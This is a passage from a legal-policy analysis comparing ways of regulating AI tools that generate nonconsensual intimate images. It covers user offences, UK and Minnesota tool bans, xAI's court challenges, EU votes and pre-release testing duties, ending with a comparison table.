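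In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes individuals criminally liable for nonconsensual intimate images, including generated ones, and required platforms to have a removal procedure by May 2026. Baldocchi points out that the Act gives victims no damages. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the Senate passed unanimously in January 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would let victims recover between $150,000 and $250,000 from people who knowingly produce, solicit or distribute the images. The "knowingly" requirement is easier to apply to a user who types a request than to a company whose software answers millions of requests that no employee reads.

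The removal duty applies to companies, but only after the picture exists. Audibert says victims of Grok often need several rounds of letters before everything is removed.

### Laws aimed at tools

A ban on "nudify" tools applies before any user has done anything. Slaughter and May wrote in June that the British offence, part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, would take effect on the 29th. It covers companies and their officers, anywhere in the world, who make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images, and it carries up to three years in prison.

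The words "for use as" are difficult to apply. An app that only undresses people in photographs is an easy case. Computer Weekly describes the offence as covering tools specifically designed to create fake sexual images, but Grok also answers questions and generates non-sexual images. A prosecutor could point to Grok's "Spicy Mode", but the company could reply that it meant the mode for fictional adults. A law that depends on a tool's purpose is much harder to apply to general-purpose products. Legislators presumably intended this, since the law could otherwise cover almost any capable image model.

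Minnesota's legislators chose a different test. Their law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create certain realistic images of identifiable people. According to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the prohibited images show an intimate body part that the original photograph does not show. A court can compare the uploaded picture with the generated one without having to ask what the tool is for.

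This test is much clearer than the British one, and it covers Grok as easily as a dedicated app. But it may be narrower in one respect, because many of the January pictures showed people in swimwear, and some might not count as showing an intimate body part, although the Amsterdam order also covers people who are only partly undressed.

xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. Сизов (2026), in *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»*, reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order in early August. Frank noted that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm to it was not immediate. In September the federal court again declined to block the law. On 2 October, however, an appeals court paused enforcement while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court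 Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and contained no reasons, so it is no guide to what the judges think of the law.

xAI's main argument is that the law is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" and on the tools people use for it. American courts are generally suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content, and ask whether the government could have reached its goal with a narrower rule. The company says that much less restrictive alternatives exist. Punishing the users might be one. The state can reply that this comes too late for the victim, who needs someone to stop the picture from being made, and that a user can be anonymous or live abroad. With civil penalties of up to $500,000, the law would give companies a strong reason to act first.

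On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a ban on AI services that undress people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The vote set Parliament's position on an amendment to the EU's AI Act but did not itself make such services illegal.

None of these tool bans fits open-weight models well. The Amsterdam order assumes that a company controls what its generator does, and Minnesota's law assumes that a company permits what users do. A developer that has published its model's weights no longer controls the copies. It could perhaps be liable for having supplied the model, but that would depend on what it knew on the day of release.

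### Testing before release

That question is easier to answer if the law requires developers to test their models. The AI Act already requires this of developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the required testing includes adversarial testing. But those duties focus on large-scale risks, and they don't plainly extend to testing whether a model will turn a photograph of a particular woman into a nude image.

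For CSAM, the first step is to make testing lawful. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. It would let authorised testers, including AI companies and child-safety organisations, check whether a model can produce such material. A company with that permission could no longer say, as xAI did in Amsterdam, that the law prevented it from finding out. Its test results would also become evidence, so a developer that released a model after seeing it fail would have a much weaker defence than one that had no lawful way to test.

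### What each approach makes decisive

The table compares these approaches as they stood in early December 2026.

| Approach | Example | Facts that decide the case | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences by users | UK offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image | What the user did and intended, and whether the person consented | In force since February 2026 |
| Bans based on a tool's purpose | UK Crime and Policing Act | What the company made or supplied the tool for | Due to take effect on 29 June 2026 |
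| Bans based on the output | Minnesota | What the picture shows that the photograph did not | Enforcement paused since 2 October 2026 |
| Orders to prevent outputs | Offlimits v. X.AI and X | Who controls the generator, and whether its safeguards work | In force, with no reported appeal |
| Privacy and data protection claims | Asato v. X.AI | Who decided how to use the person's data, and whether she could expect privacy | Awaiting a ruling |
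| Design-defect claims | St. Clair's suit | Whether a safer design was practical and would have prevented the harm | Awaiting a ruling |

None of these depends on the training data, though it could count as part of the design in the last two. Training data was decisive in the copyright case over song lyrics, and would be in a claim that a company trained a model on records of a child's abuse. But the person in an edited photograph can usually make her case without knowing what the model was trained on.

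An outsider would have trouble finding out what a model was trained on. A California law requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data, and xAI is challenging it in the federal appeals court for the western states. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law on the ground that large companies otherwise keep such information to themselves.
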